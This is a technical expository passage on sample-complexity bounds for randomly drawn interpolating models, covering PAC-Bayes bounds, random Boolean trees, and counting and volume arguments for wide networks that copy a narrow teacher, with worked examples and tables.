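A related line of work deals with learners that choose a function at random. McAllester (1999), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, combined an arbitrary prior with PAC guarantees that hold whether or not the prior is realistic. In the later form of McAllester (2003), in *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection*, the learner may use the data to settle on any distribution Q, from which it then draws a function. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training data, the average error of functions drawn from Q is at most their average training error plus

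√((D + ln(1/δ) + ln N + 2) / (2N − 1))

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the prior to Q, which measures how much Q differs from the prior. For guess and check, Q is the prior restricted to the settings that fit. D is then −ln of the fitting share, and it cannot exceed −ln p because the teacher always fits.

This also shows why choosing a single string fails. If strings have a million bits, putting all the probability on one of them gives D = 693,147. Spreading it over every string that fits gives a D of at most 69.3 when a 100-bit program is correct. McAllester observes that randomised selection can have a better guarantee than picking one model when exponentially many models fit about equally well, which is the situation redundancy creates.

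The square root makes the bound loose for learners that fit their data perfectly. It takes about 4,130 examples to bring the bound on the 100-bit program's average error below 10%. Sharper bounds for zero training error, such as that of Buzaglo and colleagues, require a number of examples proportional to (−ln p + ln(1/δ)) / ε.

The remaining difference is between bounding the average error and bounding the error of a single draw. An average error of 1% could mean that every interpolating function has an error of 1%, or that functions filling 98% of the volume make no errors and the rest do no better than a coin flip. To guarantee from the average alone that at most 5% of draws have an error of 10% or more, the average must be below 0.5%. That takes roughly 20 times as many examples as bringing it below 10%. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues covers a single draw directly, and a smaller δ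 adds only a logarithmic term to its numerator.

### Random trees of AND and OR gates

Berchenko (2024), in *Simplicity Bias in Overparameterized Machine Learning*, reached a similar result for Boolean functions, which take n binary inputs and return 0 or 1. The student is a large random tree in which each internal node is an AND or an OR gate with equal probability, and each leaf is a random input or its negation. Berchenko's "naive algorithm" applies guess and check to these trees.

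As Berchenko puts it, the functions are constructed uniformly at random and not sampled uniformly at random. The difference matters because an even choice among the functions that fit would again do no better than chance. Random construction leaves much room for redundancy. For instance, a gate that computes "x AND not x" always outputs 0. If its output feeds another AND gate, everything on the second gate's other branch becomes irrelevant, like the bits after an END marker.

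If the smallest tree that computes the correct function has L gates, a large random tree computes that function with probability at least ¼(8n)^−L, a result Berchenko takes from earlier work by Lefmann and Savický. The size of the random tree does not appear in this bound, just as C did not appear in 2^−c. The rest of the proof is as before. The search needs on the order of (8n)^L draws, and a function with accuracy a or less fits s random examples with probability at most a^s, so the search returns such a function with probability at most on the order of a^s(8n)^L. For any fixed accuracy a above one half, this probability goes to zero as n grows if L ≤ b·s/ln n, where b is a constant smaller than ln(1/a).

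For a million black-and-white images of 784 pixels each, Berchenko estimates that random search would avoid overfitting if the correct function needs on the order of 350,000 gates. That estimate uses base-10 logarithms, whereas the theorem uses natural ones, and it omits the constant b. Inserting the tree probability into the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, gives a stricter limit of about 11,400 gates, which still allows an elaborate function. Each gate contributes ln(8 × 784) = 8.7 nats, equivalent to 12.6 bits of program.

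Pakman and colleagues, including Berchenko, present the two results as one argument that treats about 1/p guesses as a finite class. The theorem on trees applies as n grows without limit, while Buzaglo and colleagues give explicit numbers for any student whose p one can bound.

Berchenko also gives an example of a deep network in which the preference for simple functions becomes extreme. The network uses ReLU units without biases, and its weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. After the first layer, every signal is zero or positive, so a layer whose weights are all negative outputs zero, and so do all the layers after it. With two units per layer, this happens in at least one layer out of 16 on average. In a network of 100 such layers, the zero function has more than 99.8% of the volume, which leaves less than 0.2% for all other teachers combined. As the depth increases, the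 p of each of these teachers approaches zero and the number of examples in the bound grows without limit.

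## Networks with rounded weights: counting the wide networks that copy a narrow one

A short program has a large share of the settings because the bits after its END marker can take any values. A wide network also has weights that can take any values without changing its function, but they are scattered over all its layers. Buzaglo and colleagues count them in Theorem 4.3, their main result on networks. The count gives a lower limit on the teacher probability p, which the general bound for guess and check converts into a number of training examples.

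### Assumptions and a running example

The theorem covers fully connected networks, where every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, that sort inputs into two classes by the sign of a single output. Every weight and bias in both the student and the teacher comes from the same finite set of Q values, including zero. With four bits per weight, for example, Q = 16 and the set could be the integers from −8 to 7. Under the uniform prior, each weight and bias of the student is equally likely to take any of the Q values, independently of the others.

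The teacher has as many layers as the student but fewer units in its hidden layers, and it labels every input correctly. The activation function must return zero when its input is zero, as ReLU and tanh do. This rules out the logistic function, which returns 1/2 at zero.

When weights are rounded, a random student can match a given teacher weight for weight with nonzero probability. If weights varied continuously, that probability would be zero, and we would have to measure the volume of near-copies instead. Weights stored on a computer are already rounded, since a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values. Drawing uniformly from those values would be an odd prior, though, because floating-point values are concentrated near zero.

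For example, a student with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one output and Q = 16 has 1,000 × 21 + 1,000 × 1,001 + 1,001 = 1,023,001 weights and biases. The teacher, with only five units in each hidden layer, has 5 × 21 + 5 × 6 + 6 = 141.

### Which weights must match, which must be zero and which are free

Pick five units in each hidden layer of the student to copy the teacher's five, and call the other 995 spare. The output unit copies the teacher's output unit. The student then computes the teacher's function whenever its weights meet these conditions:

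| Weights in the student | Condition |
|---|---|
| Weights into a copying unit from the inputs or from other copying units, and the biases of copying units | Equal to the teacher's |
| Weights from a spare unit into a copying unit | Zero |
| All weights into a spare unit, and its bias | Free |

The proof goes layer by layer. In the first hidden layer, the copying units have the same 20 inputs, weights and biases as the teacher's units, so they produce the same values. In the next layer, each copying unit receives those values through the same weights as in the teacher. The spare units contribute nothing to it because the connecting weights are zero, so it also produces the teacher's value. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, including the output.

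The spare units can produce nonzero values. Those in the first hidden layer feed those in the second, and together they form a large random network alongside the copy. Zero weights keep this network from affecting the output, so this part of the proof does not use the assumption that the activation function is zero at zero.

Now count the weights that have to take one particular value. Write d_l for the student's width at layer l and d*_l for the teacher's, with layer 0 standing for the inputs. Each copying unit in layer l constrains all d_(l−1) of its incoming weights and its bias, so the number of constraints is

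M = Σ d*_l (d_(l−1) + 1), summed over the layers.

In the example this comes to 5 × 21 + 5 × 1,001 + 1 × 1,001 = 6,111. The remaining 1,016,890 weights and biases, over 99% of the total, are free.

A random draw gives each constrained weight its required value with probability 1/Q, independently of the others. Hence p is at least Q^(−M), and −ln p is at most M ln Q. In the example, this upper limit is 6,111 × 2.773 = 16,943. For an error of ε = 0.1 and a failure probability of δ = 0.05, the general bound gives (16,943 + 11)/0.1, or about 169,500 examples. In the earlier comparison with programs, the teacher corresponds to a program of 24,444 bits, four for each constraint.

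### A scale factor for each unit

The second half of the theorem covers networks in which every unit multiplies its weighted sum by an adjustable scale factor γ, so that it computes σ(γ(w·x) + b) instead of σ(w·x + b). Many practical networks contain something similar. For example, batch normalisation standardises each unit's values over a batch of examples and then rescales them by a learned factor.

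A scale factor gives a cheaper way to neutralise a spare unit. If its scale factor and its bias are both zero, the unit computes σ(0), which is zero by assumption. Its incoming weights are then free because γ wipes out their sum, and its outgoing weights are free because they multiply zero. The copying units must still match the teacher's weights, biases and scale factors. The number of constraints is now

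M = Σ (d*_l d*_(l−1) + 2d_l).

In the example, this gives (100 + 2,000) + (25 + 2,000) + (5 + 2) = 4,132 constraints and a bound of about 114,700 examples. The table below separates the values that must match the teacher's from those that must be zero.

| Layer | Plain: match | Plain: zero | Scaled: match | Scaled: zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 105 | 0 | 110 | 1,990 |
| Second hidden layer | 30 | 4,975 | 35 | 1,990 |
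| Output | 6 | 995 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 141 | 5,970 | 152 | 3,980 |

Most of the cost in both cases comes from neutralising spare units and very little from specifying the teacher.

### How the cost depends on the student's width

The student has 1,000 × 1,000 weights between its two hidden layers, and the teacher has 5 × 5. A plain copy constrains 5 × 1,000 of the student's weights, because each constrained weight leads to one of five copying units but may come from any of 1,000 units. This number is the geometric mean of the two sizes, the square root of 1,000,000 × 25. Because this block holds most of the weights in a wide network, Buzaglo and colleagues describe the number of weights a plain copy constrains as, very roughly, the geometric mean of the student's size and the teacher's. The geometric mean of the total sizes, 1,023,001 and 141, is about 12,000, twice the true count, because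 most of the teacher's weights lie in its first layer, where a copy needs no zeros.

With scale factors, the number of samples needed depends on the sum of the teacher's size and a term proportional to the student's width. In their conference slides, Buzaglo and colleagues simplify this to a rule of thumb that the number of samples is on the order of the number of parameters in the teacher plus the number of neurons in the student.

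The two formulas are easier to compare by the number of zeros each additional spare unit requires. In a plain network, the unit needs a zero on each connection to a copying unit in the next layer. In the example, that means five zeros for a spare unit in the first hidden layer and one for a spare unit in the second. In a scaled network, a spare unit needs two zeros, whatever the width of the teacher. Scale factors therefore reduce the number of constraints when the teacher's next layer has more than two units.

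With a single hidden layer, scale factors save no constraints. The next layer is the single output unit, so a spare hidden unit requires one zero in the plain count and two in the scaled count. For 20 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and a teacher with five hidden units, the plain network has 1,106 constraints and the scaled network has 2,107, which give bounds of about 30,800 and 58,500 examples respectively. A scaled network can also cut off its spare units by zeroing their outgoing weights, and counting those copies instead gives almost the same bound as for the plain network, so the larger bound does not mean that scale factors harm such a network.

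For comparison, one can ignore the teacher's size and apply the finite-class bound to every function the student can compute. A student with M weights can compute at most Q^M functions, so the bound is (M ln Q + ln(1/δ))/ε. The next table shows how the bounds change with the student's width when the teacher's width is fixed at five units per layer.

| Units per hidden layer | Weights in the plain student | Examples, plain | Examples, scaled | Examples, whole student class |
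|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12,301 | 19,800 | 14,900 | 341,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,023,001 | 169,500 | 114,700 | 28.4 million |
| 10,000 | 100,230,001 | 1.67 million | 1.11 million | 2.8 billion |

For Q = 16 and ε = 0.1, counting the whole class gives a bound that requires about 28 examples per weight, so it cannot explain why a network generalises with more weights than examples. Theorem 4.3 can explain this if the student is wide enough, because its bound on the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the width, while the number of weights grows with the square of the width. At 100 units per layer, the theorem's plain bound still exceeds the number of weights, but it is a sixth of that number at 1,000 units and a sixtieth at 10,000.

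*Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) summarises the result as a sample complexity that does not explicitly depend on the number of parameters. This is accurate, but both formulas still contain the width. Making the student ten times wider raises the number of examples needed for the guarantee nearly tenfold, and with unlimited width there is no guarantee. Because that number is only an upper limit, the theorem does not prove that wider networks do worse. In a model based on matrix factorisation, however, more width does make random search perform worse.

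The learner does not need to know the teacher's widths. The guarantee holds for every teacher that produces the correct labels and fits inside the student, so the smallest bound given by any such teacher applies. If the only such teachers are as wide as the student, the plain formula counts every weight, and the bound is no better than the whole-class bound.

### More copies than the proof counts

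The proof counts only one family of copies, so the true p can be larger than Q^(−M). In the two-unit network, for example, 10 of the 81 weight settings copy ReLU(x). The proof fixes both weights of the first unit and sets the second unit's outgoing weight to zero, and these three constraints leave only 3 settings. The other seven use the second unit as the copy or make the spare unit idle with a zero incoming weight.

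In the large example, allowing the copying units to be anywhere in their layers changes very little. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to place five distinct units among 1,000, so counting placements in both hidden layers can raise p by a factor of at most 10³⁰. The number of examples depends on p only through its logarithm, so the gain is at most 690 examples out of 169,500.

Combining the two ways of neutralising spare units lowers the bound further. In the scaled network, this means setting the scale factor and bias to zero for each spare unit in the first hidden layer, but only the output weight to zero for each spare unit in the second. This reduces the number of constraints from 4,132 to about 3,140, and the bound from 114,700 to about 87,000 examples.

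These counts all omit some copies. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) describes how a minimal network expands into a wider one with the same output. For instance, two units can both copy one teacher unit's incoming weights and split its outgoing weight between them, such as 5 into 2 and 3. If the weights are continuous and every hidden layer has at least one extra unit, all these expansions form a single connected set. Theorem 4.3 does not show how much including them would improve the bound for rounded weights.

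### Convolutional networks, transformers and extra layers

Image networks usually consist of convolutional layers, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter outputs a new image, called a channel. Buzaglo and colleagues extend the theorem to these networks by replacing units with channels. The only new quantity is k, the number of weights in a filter, which is 9 for a filter of 3 × 3 pixels. If layer l has c_l channels in the student and c*_l in the teacher, it contributes k_l c*_l c_(l−1) + c*_l constraints in the plain case and k_l c*_l c*_(l−1) + 2c_l with a scale factor per channel. The final layer, which turns the channels into a label, adds a few more.

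Scale factors matter more in convolutional networks than in fully connected ones. Suppose a layer of the student turns 64 channels into 64 new ones with 3 × 3 filters, and the matching layer of the teacher turns 8 channels into 8. The student's layer has 36,928 weights and biases. A plain copy constrains 4,616 of them and a scaled copy only 704. Disconnecting a spare channel takes nine zeros for each of the teacher's channels in the next layer, while switching it off still takes two zeros.

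The same counting works for attention layers, the main component of transformers, if the student has redundant attention heads and no layer normalisation. Layer normalisation uses the mean and spread of all the values in a layer, so the spare units would interfere with the copy. *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2026) does this count for transformers without layer normalisation.

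They also allow the student to have more layers than the teacher. Every transformer layer adds its result to its input, so an extra layer preserves the teacher's output if it adds zero at the positions that hold that output. In each extra layer, this constrains only the weights that write to those positions, and their number is proportional to the teacher's width times the student's. Madhow and Wang also cover deeper students, but for ordinary ReLU networks with continuous weights.

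Rizvi-Martel and colleagues take their teachers from C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs researchers can translate into transformers. Their example program checks whether a string of brackets is balanced. It has seven operations and nine variables, so a transformer of width 18 plus a constant can run it. For a student with L layers of width d, the number of examples that suffice grows in proportion to Ld, rather than the Ld² obtained by counting the whole class. This turns a result about what transformers can compute into one about what random search can learn. It applies to strings from the training distribution, which has a maximum length, so it doesn't show whether the student would handle longer strings. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues acknowledge that, as in Theorem 4.3, they count only one way to embed the teacher.

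### How large a teacher ImageNet would allow

Nobody knows the size of the smallest teacher for real images because, according to Buzaglo and colleagues, no network has reached zero test error even on handwritten digits. They therefore work backwards for ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. They put the number of images and the test error of a standard trained network into the bound, then solve for the largest teacher consistent with both.

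They use two ResNets, with 18 and 50 layers, and round the weights to two bits (Q = 4), which lowers accuracy by less than half a percentage point. They also assume that the teacher's number of channels is the same fraction α of the student's in every layer.

| Student | Test error ε | Teacher's fraction of the channels α | Weights in the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.30 | 0.125 | about 241,000 |
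| ResNet50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | about 159,000 |

For ResNet18, the bound allows about 1.28 million × 0.30 / ln 4 = 277,000 constraints. The teacher's weights use most of these, and neutralising spare channels uses some of the rest. ResNet50 makes fewer errors, which lowers the limit to about 231,000, and it has many more channels to neutralise, so fewer constraints remain for its teacher's weights.

A teacher of this kind for ResNet18 would have 8 channels in its early layers and 64 in its last ones. It would be much smaller than the full network, which has about 11.7 million weights, but could still compute very complicated functions. It is encouraging that the bound does not require an absurdly small teacher, but the estimate is not evidence that such a teacher exists. The calculation would produce a figure for any data set and any error rate, even if no narrow network could fit the data. A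 failed attempt to train a narrow network would not rule out such a teacher either, because gradient descent has more trouble finding a perfect fit in a small network, even when one exists.

The estimate differs from the theorem in other ways. Theorem 4.3 covers two classes, although the counting extends naturally to 1,000. The theorem requires the teacher to reproduce every label exactly, and some ImageNet labels are wrong. The estimate also uses test errors from networks trained by gradient descent, while the theorem concerns networks drawn at random.

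### Rules that prefer small networks explicitly

Buzaglo and colleagues compare guess and check with three rules that search directly for a small network. The first chooses the widths that give the fewest weights while still fitting the data. The second keeps the student's full width but chooses the weight setting with the fewest nonzero weights. The third chooses the setting with the smallest norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

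The narrowest-network rule does best in the running example. At most 93 pairs of hidden widths give a network with 141 weights or fewer, so the rule chooses from at most 93 × 16¹⁴¹ networks. By the finite-class bound, about 4,000 examples are enough. This is close to the number needed if the teacher's widths were known in advance, and it does not depend on the student's width.

The sparsest-network rule also has a bound that does not depend on the student's width. It pays extra because a sparse network can put its connections anywhere, so describing it means giving the position of each nonzero weight as well as its value. With M* for the number of weights in the teacher, the bound is

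N = (2M* ln(M* + d₀) + M* ln Q + ln(1/δ)) / ε,

which gives about 18,300 examples here.

| Learning rule | Sufficient number of examples |
|---|---|
| Narrowest network that fits | 4,000 |
| Sparsest network that fits | 18,300 |
| Random network that fits, with scale factors | 114,700 |
| Random network that fits, plain | 169,500 |
| Any plain network that fits | 28.4 million |

A random draw gets much, but far from all, of the benefit of an explicit preference for small networks. In the plain case, its bound is about 40 times that of the narrowest-network rule. Its bound is smaller than that of the sparsest-network rule for plain students with up to 90 units per hidden layer, because neutralising so few spare units adds less to the bound than specifying where every connection goes. These bounds are upper limits on the number of examples each rule needs. The actual numbers could be lower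 and could rank the rules differently.

For the smallest-norm rule, Buzaglo and colleagues use earlier bounds that depend on the norm of the learned weights and not on the student's width. Those bounds require a margin, meaning that the output must stay some distance from zero, where the predicted class flips. Whole-number inputs and weights together ensure a margin, because any nonzero output is then at least 1 in size, but rounded weights alone do not. The norm-based bound grows exponentially with the number of layers L, as Q to a power proportional to L, while the bound in Theorem 4.3 adds a term for each layer. The norm-based bound is therefore better suited to very wide, shallow students, and Theorem 4.3 to deeper ones.

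### What a narrow teacher can and cannot compute

A network is narrow if it has few units, however many connections it has. A network with few connections spread over many units is sparse but not narrow, and copying it by this method may require fixing many of the wide network's weights. The theorem therefore differs from the "lottery ticket hypothesis" of Frankle and Carbin, according to which a large random network contains a sparse subnetwork that can do as well as the whole. Other researchers derive guarantees by compressing the trained network, but this theorem requires only that some small network with the correct labels exists.

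The seven-unit formula for parity shows that a narrow teacher need not be smooth either. The formula extends to 30 bits, using 30 units and whole-number weights from −32 to 31 (Q = 64). A plain student with one hidden layer of 1,000 units copies this teacher if it meets 30 × 31 + 1,001 = 1,931 constraints. By Theorem 4.3, guess and check with about 80,400 random examples then has at least a 95% chance of finding a function that agrees with parity on more than 90% of inputs. These examples cover less than 0.01% of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) possible inputs.

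The lower limit on parity's volume here is only 64^(−1931), which is consistent with De Palma and colleagues' result that parity is rare among random networks. The guarantee still holds because it depends only on the logarithm of that volume.

Narrowness restricts a fully connected teacher whose first hidden layer has fewer units than there are inputs. The teacher in the running example has 20 inputs but only five units in its first layer, so everything it computes depends on five weighted sums of the inputs. The input can move any distance along at least 15 independent directions without changing those sums, so the teacher's label stays the same. If the correct label depends on all 20 inputs in a way that five sums cannot capture, no teacher with this first layer can produce it, and a wider teacher has more weights to copy.

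Buzaglo and colleagues give two reasons why this may matter less in practice. Many real data sets vary mainly along a few directions, so a teacher that uses only those directions loses little. Convolutional networks largely avoid the problem because a colour image has only three input channels, and even a narrow teacher can have more than three channels in its first layer. They add that narrow networks need depth to compute complicated functions, which might be one reason why deep architectures work well on realistic data, though this is a conjecture and not part of the theorem.

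### Agreement with the teacher without a narrow interior

With 169,500 examples, the theorem guarantees that guess and check has a 95% chance of returning a network that disagrees with the teacher on fewer than 10% of new inputs. The theorem does not describe how that network computes its answers. The proof uses copies of the teacher to put a lower bound on the volume of weight settings that give correct labels, but these copies may be a tiny part of all the settings that fit the training data. The drawn network could use all 2,000 of its hidden units and still agree with the teacher on most inputs. Similarly, Madhow and Wang's proof uses a small subnetwork that memorises wrong labels, but they do not expect the drawn network to contain it.

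*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) explains that, for certain activation functions, a wide student that reproduces a teacher's numerical output exactly can contain only duplicates of the teacher's units, units whose contributions cancel out, and units with a constant output. Merging the duplicates and removing the rest would recover the teacher. Guess and check compares only the signs of the outputs, and only on the training examples, so it can also accept networks of a very different kind.

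Buzaglo and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that drawing weights at random favours sparse internal representations, and they looked for the same effect in a simpler model. In a diagonal linear network, each input's coefficient is a product of weights, one per layer. They drew such networks from a Gaussian prior, conditioned on fitting data in which a single input mattered. The draws favoured sparser solutions, but only in deep networks, and networks with two or three layers generalised hardly better than those with one. Theorem 4.3 holds even with a single hidden layer, so the experiment gives at best partial support to their broader interpretation. It also concerns which inputs the model uses, not how many hidden units it needs.

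### The number of draws

As with programs, the guarantee does not cover computing time. In the running example, p is guaranteed to be at least 16^(−6111), or about 10^(−7358), for the plain student, so the average number of draws could be as high as 10^7358. For the student with scale factors, the limit is about 10^4975. These are upper limits because another function may fit the data before a copy of the teacher is drawn. Even so, no plausible reduction would make the search practical.

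## Networks with continuous weights: volume in place of counting

With continuous weights, a random student has zero probability of copying a narrow teacher exactly, so a guarantee has to be based on the volume of near-copies in weight space. That volume depends on how far each weight can move before the network stops fitting the data.

Suppose a network computes abx, where x is the input and the weights a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. The function depends only on the product ab. The weight settings form a square of area 4, and those that compute exactly 0 or exactly 0.5x form lines and curves with no area. We can compare the two functions by volume if we allow the product to be off by up to 0.01. The settings with |ab| below 0.01 form a cross along the two axes with an area of about 0.224, and those with ab within 0.01 of 0.5 form two thin curved strips with a total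 area of about 0.028. With this tolerance, the zero function has about eight times the volume of 0.5x.

The reason is again redundancy. If a is close to zero, the output is close to zero whatever the value of b. To produce 0.5x, a must be at least about 0.5 in absolute value, and b must then lie in an interval no wider than about 0.04. For a small tolerance τ, the area is 4τ(1 + ln(1/τ)) for the zero function and about 4τ ln 2 for 0.5x. The ratio of the first area to the second grows slowly as the tolerance shrinks, from 8 at τ = 0.01 to 21 at τ = 0.000001.

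### Angular margins in two-layer networks

Buzaglo and colleagues extend their guarantee to continuous weights in Theorem 5.6, but only for networks with one hidden layer and no biases. The activation function is the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers by a constant factor instead of replacing them with zero. Each hidden unit's incoming weights form a vector of length one with a uniformly random direction, and so do the output weights.

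A hidden unit's weighted sum is positive on one side of a plane through the origin and negative on the other. Every training input is at least an angle α, the first-layer margin, from every such plane in the teacher. If a student unit's weight vector is within α of a teacher unit's, the two units put every training input on the same side. The near-copies of a teacher unit fill a cone around its weight vector. In 20 dimensions, a cone with a half-angle of 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) contains roughly one direction in 10²⁰. A similar angle β, which must be larger than α, measures how far the teacher's output stays from zero, where the predicted class flips.

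Write d₀ for the number of inputs, and d₁ and d₁* for the numbers of hidden units in the student and the teacher. Apart from smaller terms, the theorem replaces −ln p in the bound on the number of examples with

d₁*d₀ ln(1/sin α) + d₁ ln(1/sin γ) + ½d₁* ln d₀

where cos γ = cos β / cos α. With rounded weights, a plain copy in a network of this shape costs ln Q for each of the d₁*d₀ weights into the copying units and each of the d₁ output weights. Here 1/sin α and 1/sin γ take the place of Q, so large margins act like coarse rounding.

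However, the margins can be very small. Buzaglo and colleagues found that for Gaussian inputs they are near the level of numerical precision, which makes the bound no better than the one for rounded weights. They note that with a random teacher, α shrinks roughly as 1/(N d₀ d₁*), where N is the number of examples. For 50,000 examples, 500 inputs and 1,000 teacher units, α is 4 × 10⁻¹¹ up to a constant, so copying a weight adds about as much to the bound as it would with 35-bit rounding. They expect larger margins in some real data, since few photographs show something between a dog and a bird.

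The output margin is also limited because its definition includes the student's width, which implies that sin β cannot exceed √(d₁*/d₁). With five teacher units and 1,000 student units, β is at most about 4 degrees, and each student unit adds at least 2.6 to the bound, compared with 2.8 for a four-bit output weight. Even ideal data would therefore give little advantage over coarse rounding for the spare units, and the amount each unit adds to the bound grows slowly as the student gets wider.

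### Deep lifts: switching off the spare units

Madhow and Wang allow more than one hidden layer. Their networks use ordinary ReLU units with biases, and every weight is drawn uniformly between −B and B. The labels are numbers instead of classes. A network interpolates if each of its training outputs is within τ of the label, and its error is the probability that its output on a new input is off by more than τ. The teacher has d hidden layers of w units each, and the student has D hidden layers of W units each. The teacher must be within τ/2 of the correct function on every possible input, which leaves τ/2 for errors in the student's copy of the teacher.

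If the student is deeper than the teacher, the proof first pads the teacher with layers that pass their values on unchanged. This is easy with ReLU, because the values are never negative after the first layer. The proof then "lifts" the padded teacher into the wider student, where some units copy the teacher's, as with rounded weights, and the rest are spare. With rounded weights, a plain copy sets the connections out of the spare units to zero and leaves those into them free. When weights are continuous, settings with connections of exactly zero have no volume, and merely small connections would let some of the spare units' output through, so Madhow and Wang switch the spare units off and leave their outgoing connections free.

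A wide network can switch off its spare units with strongly negative biases. If a spare unit's bias is close to −B and its connections from the inputs and the copying units are small, its weighted sum cannot be positive, so ReLU outputs exactly zero. The spare units in the next layer then receive nothing from it, whatever the connecting weights are, so the same argument works layer by layer. Because ReLU is zero for all negative inputs, a whole range of weights keeps the unit off.

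Take the earlier example of a student with 20 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,000 units and one output, and a teacher with five units per hidden layer. The weights fall into three groups:

| Group | Weights | Length of the allowed interval | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carried | Those that copy the teacher's | ρ | 140 |
| Suppressed | Those into spare units from inputs and copying units, and the spare units' biases | 2ρ′ | 26,865 |
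| Free | All those out of spare units | 2B | 995,995 |

The teacher has 140 weights instead of 141 because the output has no bias here. The suppressed group contains more weights than the 5,970 set to zero in the plain rounded copy, mainly because each spare unit in the first hidden layer now has 20 input connections that must be kept small.

### How far the weights can move

The sizes of ρ and ρ′ depend on a property of the teacher that Madhow and Wang call structured stability, which involves three numbers, H, L and C. No hidden unit's value exceeds H. If each weight moves by at most r, where r is at most 1/C, the hidden values stay below H + 1 and the output changes by at most Lr. A carried weight can therefore vary over an interval whose length ρ is the smallest of τ/(2L), 1/C and 1. The width of the suppressed intervals depends on H, because larger values in the copying units make it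 harder to keep a spare unit off.

Since the weights vary independently within their intervals, the volume of the lifts is a product of interval lengths:

(2B)^F × (2ρ′)^S × ρ^K

where F, S and K are the numbers of free, suppressed and carried weights. Dividing by the volume of the whole weight space removes the free weights and leaves a share of (ρ′/B)^S × (ρ/2B)^K. This corresponds to Q^(−M) in the count for rounded weights, with B/ρ′ and 2B/ρ in place of Q.

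The rest of the proof repeats the comparison of volumes used for programs. Every lift fits the training data, so the lifts' share replaces p. The probability of drawing a bad interpolator is therefore at most e^(−εN) divided by that share.

Suppose that the weights and inputs in the example lie between −1 and 1 and that τ = 0.01. A unit in the first hidden layer then has a value of at most 20 + 1 = 21, and one in the second at most 5 × 21 + 1 = 106, so H = 106. Madhow and Wang's general formula gives L = 17,825. Carried weights can vary over an interval of only 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, while suppressed weights can range over 0.0037. The negative logarithm of the lifts' share is

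140 × 15.8 + 26,865 × 6.29 ≈ 171,000

For an error of 0.1 and a failure probability of 0.05, this bound requires about 1.71 million examples, which is ten times as many as for the plain student with four-bit weights and more than the student's 1.02 million weights. With 10,000 units per layer, the bound rises to 17 million examples, but the student has 100 million weights. As with rounded weights, the bound falls below the number of weights only for very wide students.

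### The general rate and the cost of depth

Theorem 3 puts this in a form that requires no knowledge of the teacher's stability. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is below

(c·wWD ln q + ln(1/δ)) / N

where c is a constant that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs, and ln q is at most (d + 2) ln(16BwD(d₀X + 2)/τ) for inputs between −X and X and τ up to 1. Ignoring logarithms, the error falls as wdWD/N. Again, the best teacher that fits inside the student sets the rate.

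For rounded weights, counting gives roughly wWD ln Q. The continuous bound depends on the widths and the student's depth in the same way, but has an extra factor of d. Each layer of the teacher can magnify a disturbance by up to Bw, so a small change in an early weight can grow by a factor of up to (Bw)^d by the time it reaches the output. The allowed weight intervals must shrink accordingly. Because the bound depends on their length only through its logarithm, this exponential growth contributes at most a factor of d.

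The padding layers do not increase this exponent. They copy their input, so a disturbance in one of them adds to earlier disturbances but hardly multiplies them, and a shallow teacher remains fairly stable when padded to the student's depth. The bound still depends on the student's depth through the factor D, because every layer has spare units to switch off.

The bound requires only that a stable teacher exists. As Madhow and Wang point out, it does not show that the randomly drawn network is itself stable. They also prove versions for data with some wrong labels, for targets that no network matches everywhere, and for classification, where the teacher's score for the correct class must exceed the others by a margin.

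### Smooth functions and averages of many units

Approximation theory can show that a narrow teacher exists, even though a learner is not usually given one. It studies how large a network must be to come within τ of any function of a given kind. Madhow and Wang combine approximation results with their theorem in two examples.

One example is the class of Hölder functions, which have a smoothness s, roughly the number of times they can be differentiated. Approximating such a function of d₀ inputs to within τ takes a network with on the order of τ^(−d₀/s) weights, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a smaller τ requires a larger teacher. If τ is chosen to balance the two sources of error, and the student is not much larger than the teacher requires, the average absolute error with N examples is on the order of N^(−s/(s+2d₀)). For two inputs and s = 2, the exponent is −1/3, so halving the error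 takes eight times as many examples. For 20 inputs, it is −1/21, and halving the error takes about two million times as many. Random interpolators thus still have the usual difficulty learning general functions of many inputs, because the teacher may have to be very large.

Barron functions, which can be written as an average over infinitely many ReLU units with a limited total weight, give a much better rate. A finite number r of units approximates such a function well. Madhow and Wang stack these units in successive layers instead of putting them all side by side in one wide layer. Their teacher therefore has r layers but only 2d₀ + 3 units per layer, or 43 for 20 inputs. In each layer, 2d₀ units carry a copy of the input, one unit computes the next term of the sum, and two units keep running totals of the positive and negative terms.

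This teacher is deep, but it computes each term from the copied input, not from the previous term. Disturbances therefore add up in proportion to depth instead of multiplying, and the extra factor of d shrinks to a logarithm. The mean squared error falls as (W/N)^((d₀+3)/(2d₀+3)) if the student's depth matches the teacher's. With 20 inputs (d₀ = 20), halving the error takes about 3.7 times as many examples. For a fixed number of inputs and a fixed student width, the exponent matches the best known for noiseless data.

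The comparison suggests that narrowness alone is not the right measure of a teacher. Two networks can have the same size and compute the same function, yet differ greatly in how precisely a student must copy their weights. Counting rounded weights misses this difference, because each copied weight adds a penalty of ln Q regardless of its effect.

### A threshold for zero error

The results so far show only that the error shrinks as examples are added. In *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi compare dimensions instead of volumes to prove that, under stronger assumptions, the error drops to exactly zero after a finite number of examples.

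The set of all weight settings has a dimension equal to the number of weights. The settings that compute the teacher's function exactly form a smaller set, whose dimension is the number of directions in which the weights can vary without changing the function. The threshold is

number of weights − dimension of the teacher's set + 1

With at least this many examples, a random exact interpolator computes the teacher's function with probability 1.

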